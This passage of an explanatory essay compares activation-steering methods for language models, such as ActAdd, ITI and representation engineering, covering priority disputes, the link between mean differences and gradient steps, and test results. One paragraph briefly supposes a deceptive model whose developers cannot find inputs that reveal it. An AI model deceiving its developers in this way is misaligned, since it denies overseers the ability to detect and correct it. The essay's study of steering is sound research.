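These percentages are not comparable with ITI's 65.1% on Alpaca, because ITI's score is based on answers that the model writes itself. Li's team got its directions from labelled TruthfulQA answers, while Zou and colleagues got theirs from a general set of instructions, to avoid giving their methods information about the test.

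### A second test of "Love" minus "Hate"

*Representation Engineering* also tests ActAdd's best-known prompt pair, "Love" and "Hate". It uses the difference between their activations as a direction for how pleasant a situation is, and compares it with four directions found from a set of short scenarios. PCA and a clustering method find two of these without labels. The other two are the mean difference and the weights of a trained classifier.

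They tested each direction on the 13-billion-parameter model in three ways:

- **Reading:** whether the direction could identify the more pleasant of two scenarios.
- **Steering:** whether adding it made the model continue 250 unfinished scenarios more positively than subtracting it did, according to a separate sentiment classifier.
- **Removal:** whether the accuracy of the readings fell when the team removed the part of the activations that lies along the direction.

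The "Love" minus "Hate" direction worked well for reading and for steering the model towards pleasant text, but removing it made no noticeable difference, apparently because the model also represents pleasantness in other directions. The classifier's weights were the best for reading but had little or no effect on what the model wrote. The mean difference did best overall.

This agrees with what Li's team found in attention heads, using a different concept and model. In both studies, subtracting averages gave a better steering direction than training a classifier. That counts in favour of ActAdd's basic operation, although both teams averaged over many examples, while ActAdd uses a single pair.

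### Who came first

Li's team announced *Inference-Time Intervention* on 11 June 2023, on the AI alignment forum where the first ActAdd post had appeared in May. *Representation Engineering* followed in October, two months after the ActAdd preprint.

Turner and colleagues describe ITI as a similar method that Li's team developed independently, which is consistent with the two methods being published only a few weeks apart. They stress that ITI needs labelled data and dozens to hundreds of examples. They say that representation engineering followed their own work.

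Zou's team gives a compatible account, citing both ActAdd and ITI as earlier work on editing activations. They describe ActAdd as the culmination of a series of blog posts and present their own techniques as improvements on this line of research. They also trace the idea of concept directions to older work on image models and word vectors, so ActAdd was only one of their starting points.

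## Do the three claimed differences hold up?

All three differences hold, but only narrowly. ActAdd computes its vector without gradients, but so does the best version of ITI, and the user still has to search for settings that work. One prompt pair can be enough, although vectors from many pairs are more reliable. Adding the vector to the residual stream is barely a difference, because Subramani, Suresh and Peters had already done that.

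### No optimization

Turner's team announced their paper in *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*, where they called the method unusual because it needs no gradient descent and no training data apart from the prompt pair. This is true of computing the vector, but choosing the prompts, layer and coefficient involves a search. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) report in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* that they picked layers and coefficients by grid search (trying combinations of values and keeping the best) and revised their prompt pairs until the examples worked. They don't give full statistics on the search, so it is unclear how much effort a typical vector took. In their experience, good settings carry over from one use to the next, but they concede that having to choose them makes ActAdd less convenient than prompting.

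The team chose which vectors to show and the best sample from each. They picked 12 vectors that seemed to show something distinctive, then dropped one because its first three samples were unusually weak. For the opening example, they drew 30 samples because they wanted a striking change of tone without swearing.

This makes ActAdd look more dependable than it is, but the examples were not just luck. The team fixed their sampling settings before the experiments, and later asked an outside researcher who didn't know those settings to find ones that worked well for the unsteered model. All the examples still worked with the new settings.

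Trying out prompts and settings by hand is optimization in a loose sense, but it is a much smaller search than the gradient descent Subramani's team ran for every sentence.

### Subtraction before ActAdd

Steering by subtraction is older than ActAdd. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors support arithmetic. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lies close to the vector for "queen". In 2015 Anders Larsen and colleagues did something similar with a model that generates images. They subtracted the average internal vector of images without an attribute from the average of images with it, then added the result to the vectors of other images to change them. A year later Tom White made a "smile vector" this way, and found that the two groups of photos needed the same balance of men and women, because otherwise the vector also made faces less masculine.

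Turner and several colleagues had themselves used a single pair in early 2023, on a small network trained to find cheese in a maze. They ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and took the difference between the activations. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the network behave as if the cheese weren't there, but adding it had little effect.

The May 2023 post cited all of this work. Its claim to be first covered only language models, and only vectors found without optimization.

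### The dispute over task vectors

Some readers thought that even this claim made ActAdd sound newer than it was. Dan Hendrycks, who later co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, pointed in the comments to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues had released in December 2022. Their "task vectors" come from subtracting weights instead of activations:

new weights = original weights + λ · (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

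A positive λ strengthens whatever the fine-tuning taught the model, and a negative λ weakens it. For example, fine-tuning a model on toxic text and then subtracting the task vector makes the model less toxic.

The post had covered this work in one sentence of a footnote, and Hendrycks wanted a fuller comparison, preferably with experiments. Another commenter replied that task vectors require many backward passes on a lot of data, while ActAdd needs only forward passes on a few words. Hendrycks agreed that ActAdd was more efficient but asked whether it also performed worse.

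Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, also found it hard to tell whether the post went beyond task vectors. Turner answered that the two were very different, because ActAdd changes no weights and needs no fine-tuning. Steinhardt replied that he saw the whole field as variations on one idea, which is to find a direction and use it to change a model's behavior. The direction can come from training or from averaging, and the change can be made to weights or activations, in a language model or an image model. He considered these choices fairly minor, and argued that averaging is more or less the same as one step of gradient descent. Turner thanked him and said the comment would probably improve the paper.

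The 2024 version includes task vectors in its table of related methods. But Turner and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their toxicity comparison because they wanted to compare ActAdd with lighter methods, so they did not answer Hendrycks's question about performance.

### Is averaging the same as one gradient step?

Steinhardt's remark is exactly right for a common kind of classifier. Logistic regression gives an activation x the probability

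p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·x + b))

of having some property, where θ is a list of weights and b is a single number. Suppose there are n examples, with y = 1 for those that have the property and y = 0 for the rest. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to θ is

∇L = −(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − p(xᵢ)) xᵢ

If θ and b start at zero, every p(xᵢ) is ½, so the factor in brackets is ½ for examples with the property and −½ for the others. If half the examples have the property, the gradient becomes

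∇L = −¼ (μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two groups. One step of size η therefore moves θ from zero to (η/4)(μ₊ − μ₋), which points along the mean difference. With a single prompt pair, the averages are just the two prompts' activations, so at each position the step gives ActAdd's vector, apart from its length.

What the two groups have in common cancels only if the groups are the same size. With three times as many positive examples as negative ones, the step points along 3μ₊ − μ₋, which still contains what they share.

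Im and Li (2025) prove a related result in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. They show that the mean difference is the vector v that best turns each negative activation into its positive partner, as measured by the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². If v starts at zero, a single gradient step of size ½ reaches it. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering vectors to a model of particle collisions, derives the same direction as the one along which the averages of two groups lie farthest apart. So the mean difference does solve an optimization problem, but a formula gives the solution directly.

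An important limit of the argument is that the gradient step is for the classifier, which takes recorded activations as input, so it requires no backward pass through the language model. The gradients in PPLM and in the method of Subramani and colleagues pass back through the model and depend on how its later layers respond to a change. ActAdd's subtraction uses no information about those layers, so the user finds out what the vector does only by adding it and reading the output.

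By Steinhardt's argument, then, ActAdd is close to ITI but not to the earlier gradient methods. Turner's team seem to have moved towards the same view. In August 2023, their table of related methods gave ITI its own row. In the 2024 version, they put ITI in the same row as ActAdd, under differences between prompt pairs, and say that both methods compute their vectors directly. The lack of optimization therefore distinguishes ActAdd from PPLM and the 2022 vectors, but not from ITI.

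### Do computed vectors work as well as trained ones?

Im and Li tested whether the weights of a classifier trained for 1,000 gradient steps make a better steering vector than the mean difference, which a single step gives. They also tested the main direction that PCA finds in the differences. They used a chat version of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and seeking wealth, and added every vector to the residual stream at layer 13.

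In multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability the model gave to the answer that showed the behaviour. For open questions, GPT-4 rated the written answers from 1 to 10, and the score is the gap between adding and subtracting the vector. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the results were:

| Vector | Probability when steering towards the behaviour | Probability when steering away | Gap in written answers |
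|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 71% | 23% | 1.09 |
| Classifier weights | 56% | 33% | 1.65 |
| PCA of the differences | 53% | 42% | −0.05 |

The mean difference clearly did best on multiple choice. On written answers, it did best for four behaviours and the classifier did best for the other three. The classifier's average on written answers was higher mostly because of one behaviour, accepting correction, where the gap was 7.58.

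The comparison probably understates how well the classifier and PCA methods work. The classifier's vector was much shorter than the mean difference, and Im and Li multiplied vectors by at most 3, which may not have been enough to make up for the shorter length. Their description of PCA leaves out the step in which Zou's team reverse every second difference, and without that step PCA tends to discard the direction the differences share. They also call the classifier method "ITI", although Li's team got their best results from the mean difference.

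The mean difference had a drawback too. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the wanted answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. Apparently, a vector that moves the model towards the wanted answer can push it too far when the model already favours that answer. The classifier's vector raised the wanted answer's probability on these questions for all seven behaviours.

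Newer methods train the steering vector on the model's output, which makes them a stronger alternative than a classifier's weights, since a classifier learns only to sort activations. One of them, RePS, trains a vector so that adding it makes the model prefer a text about a concept to a neutral text, and removing its direction from the activations makes the model prefer the neutral text. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), such methods can give strong control, but they are more complex to train, have more settings to tune and are harder to interpret. The paper therefore looks for ways to predict when a simple mean difference will be good enough. As of November 2026, *Who Moved My Z Boson?* still calls the mean difference the most common way to build steering vectors for language models.

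### Is one prompt pair enough?

The evidence that ActAdd needs even a pair of prompts is weak. Turner's team found that "Love" alone, with a coefficient of 10, steered badly. A commenter on the May 2023 post then compared "Love" alone with "Love" minus "Hate", both with a coefficient of 5, without knowing which method had produced which text. The commenter judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the pair more loving 12 times, and judged each more coherent 13 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur about 70% of the time, so the trial found no real difference. The team replied that their evidence for pairs came from early tests with other prompts, and that they had no experiment to cite.

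The two results are compatible. Raising the coefficient also adds more of the unrelated information in a prompt's activations, so a single prompt may work at a coefficient of 5 and fail at 10. Other researchers have removed this information by subtracting the average activation over ordinary text. The user may need to subtract some baseline, but it doesn't have to be an opposite prompt.

A harder problem is that two prompts usually differ in more than the property the user wants. Rimsky and colleagues' contrastive activation addition addresses this by averaging over many pairs. In many of these pairs, both texts contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the wanted answer and the other with the letter of the unwanted one. A single pair would mostly give the difference between "A" and "B". If the wanted answer is "A" in half the pairs and "B" in the other half,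 the difference between the letters cancels in the average and the difference in behaviour remains.

The same reasoning explains roughly how many pairs a user needs. Suppose each pair's difference is a shared vector plus noise that varies from pair to pair, and the noise is r times as long as the shared part. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the shared part, so the cosine similarity between the average of n differences and the shared part is about

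1 / √(1 + r²/n)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With r = 3, for example, one pair gives a cosine similarity of 0.32, 25 pairs give 0.86 and 250 pairs give 0.98. With no noise, one pair would give 1.

Real vectors follow this pattern. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs, using 36 datasets and 25 random samples of each size. Similarity to the reference generally rose with the number of pairs, but much faster for some datasets than others. This comparison measures how stable a vector is, not how well it steers. The study uses 250 pairs per vector by default.

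*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering itself, with coefficients from 1 to 10. Vectors made from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those made from more examples kept improving at higher coefficients and took a larger coefficient to break the text. This may be partly because averaging removes noise, which makes the vector shorter. But steering quality also improved with more examples, and the paper recommends collecting more pairs rather than looking for pairs that differ as much as possible. ActAdd does the opposite, using a single pair of strongly contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate".

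ActAdd's users can improve on these random samples by trying several pairs and keeping the best. That helps to explain why single pairs often worked for Turner's team, but it means searching by hand instead of collecting data. The search sometimes fails, as it did when the team tried to find a vector for French. A commenter later added together 56 sets of activations from sentences that began in English and ended in French, and the smallest GPT-2 then switched to something that looked like French but made little sense.

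Turner's team had not tried averaging over many pairs when they published the post, so they had not shown that one pair worked as well. Turner later co-wrote the paper on contrastive activation addition, which uses many pairs.

Gradient-based methods can also work from very little data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* studies vectors found by gradient descent from one example. The post describes contrastive activation addition as simple, efficient and effective when a user has contrasting examples, but notes that a user may have none. For instance, if a model is deceptive, its developers may not know any inputs that reveal this. This is less of a problem for ActAdd, because anyone can write two prompts about honesty, but the difference between their activations may not match the deception inside the model.

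### The residual stream

In their first post, Turner's team wrote that they were not the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to the residual stream. They cited Subramani and colleagues, and Hernandez and colleagues, as having done it already. ITI's shifts to attention heads also amount to adding a constant to the stream. The methods differ more in which token positions they change:

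| Method | Positions that get an addition | Same vector at each position? |
|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | All, or only the first | Yes |
| Hernandez and colleagues | One token, such as a name | Only one position |
| ITI | Every token the model writes | Yes |
| Rimsky and colleagues | All after the user's prompt | Yes |
| Turner and colleagues | The first few | No |

ActAdd adds a different vector at each position because it treats a whole prompt as something to add. Adding a prompt's activations to a residual stream of zeros before the first layer, with a coefficient of 1, would give the same result as running the model on that prompt. ActAdd subtracts a second prompt's activations from the first's and adds the difference to those of another text at a later layer.

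This probably does not help, since Zou's team got better results from their last-token variant. A single vector is also easier to average over pairs of different lengths, and the user can add it to text of any length.

The residual stream seems to be a good place to steer. Im and Li compared four places within each layer: the output of the attention heads, the stream after the layer adds that output, the output of the feedforward network, and the stream after the layer adds that too. The last usually worked best, and performance peaked in the middle layers. This supports ActAdd's choice of where to steer, although Subramani's team had chosen much the same place a year earlier.

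Future methods may be more likely to keep ActAdd's practice of adding a vector only at the start of a text. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains steering vectors that are applied only to the prompt, not to the tokens the model generates. ActAdd has the same restriction but doesn't use optimization to find its vectors.
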